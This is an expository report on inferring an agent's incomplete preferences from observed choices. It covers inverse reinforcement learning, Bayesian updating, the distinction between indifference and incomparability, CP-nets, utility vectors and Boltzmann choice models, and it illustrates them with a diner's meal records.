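# Inferring an agent's partial preferences from its actions and revising them as evidence arrives

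## What it means to infer a partial preference model

Preference inference is working out what an agent prefers from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and the observer may be a researcher with a data set or an AI system that has to help somebody. Economists infer preferences to predict how people will respond to a new tax. Engineers do it when they want a robot to perform a job whose goal nobody can write down exactly. The observer sees only some of what the agent does, so the result is usually a partial preference model, which ranks some pairs of options, leaves other pairs unranked, and omits some options altogether.

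Suppose an observer keeps notes on what Ana eats. She once chose fish over soup, and another time soup over pasta. Curry has never been an option. Some days there is a jar of turmeric on the counter, but the notes have no column for it. The observer wants to know what Ana likes and what she will choose next. The example adapts a story in *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) about a diner who discovers turmeric.

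### Preferences, orders and utility

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to somebody, and it sets one thing against another. Ana prefers fish to soup if fish is better by her lights, and she is indifferent between them if they are equally good. If she neither prefers one nor is indifferent, the two are incomparable for her. Incomparability is a fact about Ana, and a gap in the notes is a fact about the observer. She may have a firm view on curry that nobody has written down, in which case curry is unranked in the model without being incomparable for her. (Philosophers also use "partial preference" for a preference in one respect, such as taste or price. Here "partial" means incomplete.)

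Four dishes make six pairs. The notes cover two of them directly, fish over soup and soup over pasta. A third follows if Ana's preferences are transitive, meaning that she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C. She should then take fish over pasta, a choice she has never faced. The three pairs that include curry remain unranked.

Transitivity is an assumption about Ana, and people sometimes violate it. The usual argument that they should not is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can sell her C, then B, then A again, leaving her with the same stamp and 30 cents less. This argument is about how a rational agent would behave, and it assumes that she would pay something for every swap. It does not show that a particular diner's preferences are consistent, so an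 observer who infers the third preference from the other two takes a small risk.

A strict partial order is a ranking that is transitive and never places an option above itself. It may leave pairs unranked, as the ranking of Ana's dishes does. In a complete order, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. If Ana ranks fish above soup and soup above pasta, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. Numbers can represent a ranking exactly in this way only if the ranking is complete and transitive. For example, any number the observer gives curry will place it above, below or level with each of the other dishes, but the notes don't support any of those positions.

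### Choices that affect later choices

Ana's recorded meals stand alone. Often, though, an action changes what the agent can do afterwards, and the standard description of that situation is a Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from these parts:

- states, the situations the agent can be in, such as what the kitchen has tonight;
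- actions, such as eating the fish;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the agent has acted, and which depend only on the present state and the action;
- a reward function, which attaches a number to a state or to an action in a state;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

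Suppose the kitchen has soup and one portion of fish tonight. Tomorrow it will have pasta, plus the fish if Ana has not eaten it. Let fish be worth 3 to Ana, soup 2 and pasta 1, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Fish tonight and pasta tomorrow are worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, while soup tonight and fish tomorrow are worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. Ana should therefore take the soup tonight even though she prefers fish, and an observer who inferred from this choice that she prefers soup would be wrong.

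The sizes of the rewards matter too. If fish is worth 30 and nothing else changes, eating it tonight yields 30.9 and saving it yields 29, so she doesn't save it. Her ranking of the dishes is the same in both cases, so an observer needs more than a ranking to recover the rewards. Decision theorists usually measure these sizes with gambles. For example, if Ana is indifferent between soup for certain and an even chance of fish or pasta, the utility of soup is halfway between the utilities of fish and pasta.

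### Going from actions back to preferences

In planning, someone supplies a reward function that represents the agent's preferences, and the planner looks for a good policy. An observer faces the inverse problem of inferring the preferences from the actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the data as containing states, actions and next states, but no rewards. Arora and Doshi define the problem formally as finding the reward function that best explains recorded sequences of states and actions, given a Markov decision process without its reward function.

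"Best explains" has no meaning until the observer assumes something about how preferences produce actions. This assumption is the choice model. The simplest one has the agent always take its best action; others allow mistakes. With a choice model in hand, the observer can use Bayes's rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence:

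P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Let H be "Ana prefers fish to soup" and let E be her taking the fish. Before the meal, the observer has no idea which she prefers, so P(H) is 0.5 and the probability that she prefers soup is also 0.5. Under the observer's choice model, she takes the dish she prefers nine times in ten. Then P(E) is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and P(H | E) is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If the model instead had her taking her preferred dish only six times in ten, P(H | E) would be 0.6. The strength of the conclusion depends on the assumed error rate as much as on the observed choice, and an impossibility result limits how far behaviour alone can correct such assumptions.

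In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to whole reward functions, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over the rewards the expert might be pursuing. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, added uncertainty about the agent's policy. In their experiments they accurately recovered the preferences of agents that acted imperfectly, then computed policies that served those preferences better than the agents' own behaviour had. A good preference model can therefore be more useful than a good copy of the behaviour, at least when the model of how the agent chooses is roughly right.

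### Where the problem comes from

Economists were the first to face the inverse problem. Early economists explained decisions by the pleasure people expected from them. Nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued for keeping only comparisons of better and worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, proposing "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". His approach, which became known as revealed preference, was meant to define preference by choice so that economics could do without mental states. Under this approach, a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first.

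According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely declined to follow him that far. If choice defines preference, an observer who sees Ana take the fish knows that she prefers it, and she cannot have chosen by mistake. If a preference is something in Ana's mind, her choice is evidence about it that could mislead the observer. Inference as described above requires the second view.

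Machine learning researchers approached the problem through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, introduced the inverse task, now known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). According to Arora and Doshi, one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Two require the agent's entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed sequences. Ng and Russell also noted that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a difficulty the field has faced ever since. To choose among these functions, they looked for the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies.

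Econometricians had meanwhile developed their own methods for inferring preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how closely these methods now agree with inverse reinforcement learning. Their example of Danish car taxes shows why inferring preferences can be worthwhile even though copying behaviour is easier. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour is a poor guide to what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated their decisions under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon emissions. A record of past behaviour alone could not have supported this forecast, which still depends on preferences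 staying the same when the taxes change.

Value learning is the wider project of having an AI system learn what people value instead of giving it a fixed objective. The motivation is that objectives are hard to write down. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. A reward of +1 for matching the speed of the car ahead, and −1 for the opposite, captures one part of a good merge but leaves out the gap to the car behind. Each further consideration needs its own term, and the designer has to balance them all. Abbeel and Ng use driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for the same reason, since drivers trade off many aims and would struggle to state the weights. Their method infers the weights from an expert's demonstrations.

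The approach works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Developers of language models also infer reward functions from human choices, though according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) the data are often noisy, partial or biased. In value learning, the machine should serve the preferences it finds without adopting them as its own. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should make coffee for that person without coming to want coffee itself.

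### Why the model is partial

Two meals are very little evidence, and more meals would not remove the difficulty entirely. Arora and Doshi point out that a reward function equal to zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Less extreme cases cause more trouble in practice. Ana's meals perfectly fit the values fish 3, soup 2, pasta 1 and curry 10, but they fit just as well if curry is −5. Curry would be the best choice for her birthday under the first set of values and the worst under the second.

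Ana may also not have ranked some of the options. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Sometimes a little thought or a taste would settle the ranking, and the observer can expect to learn it eventually. In other cases she could settle it either way, so forcing her to choose might create the preference that the choice was meant to measure. Some comparisons may never have an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. An observer who insists on a complete order will invent rankings in such cases.

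Preferences and habits may also change. Earlier studies allowed for people who are uncertain or make mistakes, but all those reviewed in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assume that the person's policy stays fixed over time. A diner who is still learning how to get what she wants does not fit that assumption.

The last and hardest source of gaps to deal with is that the observer may not know the agent's options. Cadilhac and colleagues illustrate this with The Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect and trade resources such as wood, clay and wheat. Players can attach any promises and conditions to a trade, so nobody can list the possible trades in advance. For example, one player might offer wheat later in return for a swap of clay and wood now, provided the other does not block a planned move. Each player therefore considers only a manageable part of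 the possibilities, without knowing which part the others are considering. When a player turns down an offer, an observer can guess that the player hopes for something better, but that may be a deal the observer has never thought of.

Game theory normally handles uncertainty about an opponent by assigning probabilities to possible types of player, each with a complete reward function. This works only if the list of types is complete. Bayes's rule has the same limitation because it gives no probability to a hypothesis the observer hasn't listed. Cadilhac and colleagues conclude that not knowing what is possible is a more serious problem than uncertainty among known possibilities, for which good methods exist.

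Ana's kitchen is a small example of both problems. The observer can see that curry has no place in the ranking and could put it on the menu to learn where it belongs. Turmeric is harder to account for, because nothing in the notes suggests that it matters. If Ana's liking for soup depends on whether turmeric is on the counter, she will seem to change her mind for no reason.

The observer first chooses a form for the model, perhaps a CP-net (a graph that shows which preferences depend on which circumstances) or a vector of utilities. It then treats each action as evidence, identifies what the evidence leaves open, and updates the model as more evidence arrives. When the agent does something unexpected, the observer looks for the cause, revises the preferences that conflict with the action, and adds any option or factor missing from the model. The observer can fill some gaps only by asking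 the agent, and it eventually has to act on an incomplete model.

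## Choosing how to represent incomplete preferences

Curry is missing from the ranking of Ana's dishes, which could mean that the observer has never seen her choose between curry and fish, that she is indifferent between them, or that she finds them incomparable, perhaps because curry is more exciting and fish is healthier.

An observer who wants to help Ana should treat these cases differently. If the comparison is unobserved, the observer can put both dishes on the menu and see what she does. If she is indifferent, the cheaper dish will do. If the dishes are incomparable, picking for her means making a decision she hasn't made, so it is usually better to leave the choice to her. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, draws the same distinction for public policy: an official can decide at once for indifferent people, but has a reason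 to wait and inform undecided people.

Many statistical methods allow for comparisons that are unobserved, but not for options that are incomparable. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) use purchases from an online wine retailer. They record each customer's known comparisons in a grid and fill the blank cells using the attributes of the wines and the tastes of similar customers. To correct for popular wines appearing in more comparisons than obscure ones, they give a comparison that had a one in ten chance of being seen ten times the weight of one that was certain to be seen. This is a sensible way to handle missing data, but it assumes that every customer has a definite utility for every wine, so the model cannot represent two wines as incomparable, however much data it is given.

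### Telling indifference from incomparability

Suppose Ana can't say whether she would rather have fish or curry. The small-improvement test checks whether she is indifferent between them. The observer adds a squeeze of lemon to the fish, making it slightly better to her than plain fish. If she had been indifferent between plain fish and curry, she would now choose the lemon fish over the curry. If she still can't say which she would rather have, she was not indifferent.

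The test can mislead if Ana has trouble noticing small differences. Suppose plain fish is worth 5 to her and curry 5.8, and she can tell two dishes apart only if their values differ by more than 1. Lemon adds 1.1, so she notices that lemon fish (6.1) is better than plain fish, but she can't tell whether it is better than curry. She fails the test even though she has a single scale of value. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this a limit of discernibility and distinguish it from true incomparability, which they trace to a person having more than one utility function. A larger improvement helps to distinguish the two cases. In this example, any improvement worth more than 2 must make her prefer the improved dish, whereas truly incomparable dishes may remain incomparable after much larger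 improvements.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer can sometimes tell indifference from incomparability by choices alone. Suppose Ana accepts any dish on a menu unless she prefers another dish there. Offered plain fish and curry, she accepts either. The restaurant then adds lemon fish, which she prefers to plain fish. If she is indifferent between plain fish and curry, she also prefers lemon fish to curry, so she accepts only lemon fish. If plain fish and curry are incomparable to her, she may not prefer lemon fish to curry, in which case she accepts either of those but not plain fish.

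If she is indifferent between two dishes, she should accept both or reject both, so accepting curry while rejecting plain fish reveals indecisiveness. The standard consistency condition in economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules this pattern out. Eliaz and Ok replaced it with a weaker axiom that incomplete preferences can satisfy. Indecisiveness can be distinguished from indifference this way only if every incomparable pair has a third option that is ranked against one member but not the other, as lemon fish is here.

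Gerasimou points out that the test can detect indecisiveness but can never confirm indifference. If an agent seems indifferent between two options, the options might instead be incomparable, because an agent who accepts any option that no other option beats would make exactly the same choices. An agent who can put off choosing gives better evidence. Suppose Ana chooses only when some dish is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise waits. She will accept either of two equally good dishes, but she will never choose one of two incomparable dishes while the other is available.

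Ana's notes contain neither kind of evidence. They record one dish per meal. If she takes fish on Monday and curry on Tuesday, she may be picking at random, either because she likes them equally or because she can't compare them. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) list both among the simplest explanations for why people choose differently in apparently identical situations.

### How often people have incomplete preferences

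In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let 639 participants answer "I don't know" when comparing gambles. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was; another paid $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. Participants compared each of these with 25 gambles, once with four possible answers (the first is better, the second is better, they are the same, I don't know) and once with only the first two. To reward honest answers, the researchers used the four-answer replies to estimate each person's tastes, and paid some participants according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a new question. They left comparisons answered "I don't know" out of the estimate.

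About 39 per cent of the participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they said it in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. When they had to choose, their answers violated transitivity far more often, and incompleteness and indifference explain about a third of those violations. 95 per cent reversed themselves at least once, stating a strict preference in one version and the opposite in the other. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret the reversals as incompleteness that people did not report. Mistakes would also produce reversals, but the reversals cluster in the questions where other participants said "I don't know", which favours their interpretation. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, the share who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76 per cent.

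Gerasimou's experiment used goods instead of gambles. The analysis covers 273 people at a laboratory in St Andrews who each saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs of £10 gift cards. They could select as many pairs from a menu as they liked, so they could express indifference. About half could also postpone a choice, which cost them 30 pence if that menu was later drawn for payment. Of those who could postpone, 13 per cent made choices perfectly consistent with maximizing a utility function, compared with 4 per cent of those who always had to choose. People who postpone hard choices have fewer chances to be inconsistent, but the gap remained when Gerasimou allowed for this using simulated random choosers. Utility maximization best explained the choices of about a third of all participants, and a model with incomplete preferences best explained those of another 22 per cent. None of the models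 fitted the rest well.

Bouacida, however, found that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the participants' choices than the classical model did, and that indifference was widespread. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) criticize the earlier methods in *Difficult Decisions*. People may postpone a choice because they like to keep their options open, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could not tell the algorithm that they would rather toss a coin.

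In one experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger. They also stated what chance of winning a lottery would make it worth as much as each bet, and they could give a range. Someone with definite beliefs should give one figure for each bet, and the two figures should add up to 100 per cent. Many answers met this standard, but those that didn't often fitted no model in a broad class of complete preferences, including models that allow for a taste for hedging. Everyone in this experiment wanted the money, so the difficulty lay in their beliefs about the shapes. Nielsen and Rigotti had attributed incompleteness to imprecise tastes, because "I don't know" was just as common in their experiment among people who were told the exact probabilities. Incompleteness can evidently come from either beliefs or tastes.

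The method of asking also affects which preferences people report. In an experiment described in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), 48 per cent of 104 people favoured one option over another when they chose directly, but only 12 per cent of 170 favoured it under a matching procedure, in which people state what value would make the options equally good. Some of these people probably had no clear preference until someone asked for one.

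On this evidence a model needs a way to record incomparability, although in simple comparisons it will seldom use it.

### A list of pairwise rankings

The simplest representation is a list of statements such as "fish over soup", which Ana's notes already use. The list is closed under transitivity, so it also contains "fish over pasta". Each pair can carry a label. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let human judges use four labels: better, worse, indifferent and incomparable. An observer needs a fifth label for pairs that nobody has seen compared.

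Transitivity applies to preference and indifference but not to incomparability. Ana may find plain fish incomparable with curry, and curry incomparable with lemon fish, yet still prefer lemon fish to plain fish. An observer who treated incomparability as transitive would miss that preference.

A list is easy to check because each entry points to a choice or a chain of choices. But it grows quickly, from 6 pairs for four dishes to 1,770 for 60. It also gives no information about unlisted dishes or the strength of a preference. One mistaken entry can also undermine others. If Ana took soup over pasta only because she misread the menu, the derived ranking "fish over pasta" loses its support too. The paper *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incompleteness and intransitivity together in the same experimental data, which is another reason for caution about rankings derived by transitivity. Marking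 each ranking as observed or derived makes it possible to withdraw the derived ones later.

### CP-nets

A CP-net can record that Ana prefers soup when there is turmeric and fish when there isn't, which a list has no good way to do. Boutilier and colleagues developed the form in 2004 for preferences that depend on circumstances. Each feature of an outcome is a variable in a graph, and an arrow runs from a parent variable to another variable if the parent's value affects preferences about the other. Every variable has a table giving its preferred value for each combination of its parents' values. Each of these preferences must hold whatever the values of the remaining variables.

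Cadilhac and colleagues use the example of a traveller flying from Paris to Hong Kong. She would rather fly by day than overnight. She prefers a stop if she flies by day and a nonstop flight if she flies overnight. The graph has two variables, time and stops, with an arrow from time to stops. The table for time has one row, and the table for stops has two, one for day and one for night.

Two rules turn these tables into a ranking of whole flights. Violating more of the preferences is worse than violating fewer, and where the numbers are equal, violating a parent's preference is worse than violating one that depends on it. From best to worst, the four flights are:

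| Flight | Preferences it violates |
|---|---|
| Day, with a stop | None |
| Day, nonstop | A stop by day |
| Night, nonstop | Day over night |
| Night, with a stop | Day over night, and nonstop by night |

If no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, the observer can easily find the best outcome by setting the parents to their preferred values first and then working down the arrows. For the traveller, that means choosing day and then, given day, a stop.

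A partial CP-net records only some of the table entries and represents every complete net that contains them. Suppose the observer has never learned what the traveller likes at night. The missing entry could be a preference for a stop, a preference for a nonstop flight, or indifference. All three versions rank both day flights above both night flights, with the day flight with a stop first. Only the order of the two night flights remains unknown. Cadilhac and colleagues call such a pair incomparable until someone fills in the entry, but this report calls it unranked, because the traveller may know which she prefers.

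CP-nets are compact. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 outcomes and over half a million pairs of outcomes, but the tables need at most 40 rows if no feature has more than two parents. The observer can also read a row to the agent in ordinary language and ask whether it is right. The arrows can also help with revision, because they show which preferences depend on others.

The main drawback of a net is that it does not record how much the agent cares. If the traveller wants a window seat and a hot meal, and neither wish depends on the other, the net does not rank a window seat without a meal against an aisle seat with one. The tables also have no entry for incomparability, since each complete row must show a preference or indifference. The observer also has to know the relevant variables. If a net for Ana's dinners leaves out turmeric, it will be wrong about soup no matter how carefully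 the observer fills in the rest.

### Distributions and sets of utility functions

Numbers can express strength of preference, and an observer who doesn't know which numbers are right can keep several utility functions. Ana's meals fit the values fish 3, soup 2 and pasta 1, with curry at either 10 or −5. If the observer gives each function a probability of one half, curry has an expected value of 2.5, which places it between fish and soup, although neither function ranks it there. This value misdescribes Ana if she is torn about curry. But if she has one definite utility function that the observer hasn't learned, 2.5 is the right value for deciding whether to risk cooking curry, provided that both functions use the same scale.

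The alternative is to keep the functions as a set and require them to agree. Robert Aumann proposed this in 1962 for people with imprecise tastes. Nielsen and Rigotti state his rule roughly as follows, where p and q are gambles and U is the set of utility functions:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

Here E[u(p)] is the expected utility of p. If the functions disagree about which gamble is better, the gambles are incomparable. Under this rule the agent still prefers fish to soup and soup to pasta, while curry is incomparable with all three. Truman Bewley's model applies the same rule to imprecise beliefs, using a single utility function and a set of probabilities that must agree. Later work combines the two approaches.

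A set can be ambiguous in the same way as a blank cell. The two curry values may mean that Ana is torn, or that the observer has not seen enough. In inverse reinforcement learning, the feasible reward set contains all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, and it describes only the observer's ignorance. An observer who uses sets for both purposes has to record whether each set represents the agent's conflict or the observer's ignorance.

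Distributions suit learning because evidence about one option can inform estimates of others. Benavoli and colleagues demonstrate this with customer-service decisions coded as numbers from 1 to 9. Their learner starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, which in their example makes nearby options likely to have similar utilities. It is then given eight comparisons, such as 6.5 over 3.5 and 7 over 5, and rules out the functions that contradict them. With 30 comparisons, the estimate implies the same preferences as the hidden utility function but not the same numbers, since comparisons reveal only the order.

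### Vectors of utilities

A vector gives each option several utilities, such as one for taste and one for health. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. This amounts to a small set of utility functions that must agree, except that the number of components is fixed and they may have names.

In a second example, Benavoli and colleagues give an imaginary person two utilities. Three of the options have these values:

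| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

Option 6.8 scores higher than option 2.8 on both utilities. It scores slightly higher than option 5.2 on the first utility but much lower on the second, so the two are incomparable. A weighted average would give each option a single score, but it would rank 6.8 above 5.2 only if the first utility had more than 94 per cent of the weight. The vector of utilities represents the preferences without requiring a choice of weight.

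To learn such vectors, the learner needs to see every option the person finds acceptable on a menu. From 2.8 and 6.8 she keeps only 6.8, while from 5.2 and 6.8 she keeps both. The learner starts with a Gaussian process for each utility and discards candidate pairs of functions that conflict with her choices. No option she kept may score lower than another kept option on both utilities, and no option she rejected may score higher than all the kept ones on either utility. After 100 choices among 60 options, the learner recovered both utilities up to order-preserving changes and could then assign probabilities to her choices from new menus.

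If all 100 menus had been pairs, they would have covered less than 6 per cent of the possible pairs, so much of this success depends on the assumption that similar options have similar utilities. The data were also simulated, and the learner was given the number of utilities, which was two. With real people, someone has to choose that number. Drago and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of components needed to represent a given partial order is NP-hard, so in practice no known method is fast on all large cases.

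They also prove that fitting the vectors is harder than fitting a single utility. Ideally, the loss function, which measures the error the learner tries to reduce, is convex, so that steadily reducing the loss leads to the best fit. With two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss. Suppose a judge labels two car journeys incomparable. This label is likely if the first is much faster and the second much safer, and just as likely the other way round. It is unlikely if the journeys are equally fast and equally safe, since the judge would then report indifference. The loss for this label therefore has two low regions separated by a region of higher loss, and a learner can end up in the wrong one.

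More basically, people often can't keep both options. Developers of language models, for example, commonly ask annotators to pick the better of two answers. If the person in the example has to pick between 5.2 and 6.8, she may choose differently on different days. Under the standard model, which gives each option a single utility plus random noise, an even split implies that the options are about equally good and that she makes mistakes. The model also predicts that she would reliably choose 6.8 if it were improved enough, but raising its second utility from 3.05 to 8 would leave it incomparable with 5.2. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices between incomparable options make a person look irrational, which affects when a machine should defer to her.

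### Which form to use

A list is enough for Ana's four dishes and two recorded meals, because the observer would have to guess most of the contents of anything more elaborate. If the options are combinations of features, as with flights or recipes, a CP-net is shorter and can represent the effect of turmeric once the observer knows about it. A probability distribution over utility functions is the natural choice for an observer who wants to predict what Ana will do next and thinks she has a definite preference.

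The case for a set or a vector is strongest if Ana is torn between aims she cares about and a wrong choice would have serious consequences. Either form can be collapsed into a single ranking later, but Burone and Decancq (2026) argue in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* that any way of doing this involves a normative choice. For Ana, it would mean deciding how much taste a given gain in health is worth.

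The forms can also be combined. Benavoli and colleagues, for example, learn a probability distribution over vectors, which keeps the learner's uncertainty separate from the person's own indecision. Whichever form the observer picks, the observer should keep the original record of what was on each menu and what Ana took, because it can rebuild any of the four models from that record but can't recover the menus from a finished ranking.

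## Deciding what an observed action shows

On Monday Ana took the fish when soup was also available. She may prefer fish, but she may also have picked carelessly, not noticed the soup, or believed it had gone cold. The observer's choice model determines how much weight each explanation gets, and so how much her choice shows about her preferences.

### Choice without errors

In the simplest model, the agent always takes the option with the highest utility:

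choice = argmax U(a), over all options a on the menu

Under this model, if Ana takes fish instead of soup at a single meal, then U(fish) ≥ U(soup), and the observer can discard every utility function that ranks soup higher. When actions have later consequences, the observer replaces U(a) with Q(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of acting well afterwards.

The error-free model does not allow for mistakes. If Ana chooses fish on Monday and soup on Thursday from the same menu, the only utility functions consistent with her choices give the two dishes exactly equal utility. Rawat and Rust describe the same difficulty in data on many people, who typically choose differently in situations that look the same to the observer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the error-free model is not robust to any misspecification.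 If the agent chooses in some other way, an observer who relies on this model has no guarantee of inferring the right rewards.

### Boltzmann choice

The most common remedy is to let the agent make mistakes, with bad mistakes rarer than small ones. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(βU):

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)), summing over all options b on the menu

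Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and machine learning researchers call it softmax. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent takes the better option. If fish is worth 3 to Ana, soup 2 and pasta 1, her choices from a menu of all three have these probabilities:

| β | Fish | Soup | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

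At β = 0 she picks at random, so her meals are no evidence of what she prefers. As β grows, her behaviour approaches error-free choice. With only fish and soup on the menu, the error rates of one in ten and four in ten used earlier with Bayes's rule correspond to β values of about 2.2 and 0.4.

Repeated choices also show the relative strength of preferences. Suppose Ana takes fish over soup nine times in ten, and fish over pasta 99 times in 100. Under the model, the utility gap between fish and pasta is then about twice the gap between fish and soup, whatever the value of β. Her choices don't determine the absolute size of either gap, because doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. They therefore can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

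Researchers explain the randomness in more than one way. In the econometric account that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent makes no mistakes. It takes the option with the highest U(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a part of the option's value that only the agent can see. If the ε terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the observer will see exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, with β equal to 1 divided by the spread of the ε terms. Much work in inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the agent likes varying its actions for its own sake, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify for people. They also cite Matějka and McKay (2015), who derive the Boltzmann formula for an agent for which learning about its options takes effort.

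These accounts can make the same predictions but imply different ways to help the agent. Suppose Ana takes soup on Thursday because she has a sore throat. An observer who thinks she chose it carelessly and brings her fish instead makes her evening worse.

The formula is known to handle near-duplicate options badly. With β = 1, it predicts that Ana will choose soup over fish 27 per cent of the time. If the menu lists the same soup twice, once in a white bowl and once in a blue one, the predicted total for soup rises to 42 per cent, although nothing that matters to her has changed. An observer should merge such options before applying the formula.

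β can also vary between situations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of answers, developers usually keep it fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering it where cognitive biases are likely to distort a judgment. Suppose the menu prints "soup" in huge letters and Ana takes the soup. If the observer started out undecided, lowering β from 2.2 to 0.4 cuts the probability that she prefers soup from 0.9 to 0.6. That reduction seems sensible, but the lower β would also weaken the evidence if she took the fish, which should count for more than usual because she would have chosen it despite the lettering.

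The value of an action also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about games, where the value of a move can change with the assumed planning while preferences stay fixed. For example, saving her single portion of fish for tomorrow was worth 4.7 to Ana, and eating it tonight was worth 3.9. With β = 1, she takes the soup tonight 69 per cent of the time if she plans ahead, but only 27 per cent of the time if she considers only tonight. An observer who wrongly assumes that she never plans will tend to conclude that she likes soup.

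*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found the Boltzmann model much more robust than the error-free one. With the Boltzmann model, the observer still infers rewards that lead to the correct optimal policies under many kinds of misspecification. But the model describes people only roughly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human data differ observably from data simulated with the standard models. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a wrong choice model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards and that a more accurate one reduces them.

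### False beliefs and inconsistent plans

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not average out over many observations. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats lapses as noise could predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong. Evans and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but change how the agent works out the value of each action.

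One change allows for false beliefs. The agent weighs each outcome by the probability it assigns to it, whether or not that probability is accurate:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) U(s, a), summing over the states s that the agent thinks possible

Suppose Ana can have soup at home, worth 2 to her, or cross town for fish, worth 3. She thinks the fish restaurant has a 50% chance of being open, and a wasted trip is worth 0. The trip's expected value is therefore 1.5, so she stays at home. If the restaurant was open, an observer who assumes she knew this will wrongly infer that she prefers soup to fish.

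The other change allows for inconsistent discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, the agent multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient the agent is. Take k = 1 and steps of one day. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person prefers the $110, by 110/32 = 3.44 to 100/31 = 3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person switches to the $100. An agent with a constant discount factor γ never reverses in this way, because an extra day always multiplies the value by the same number.

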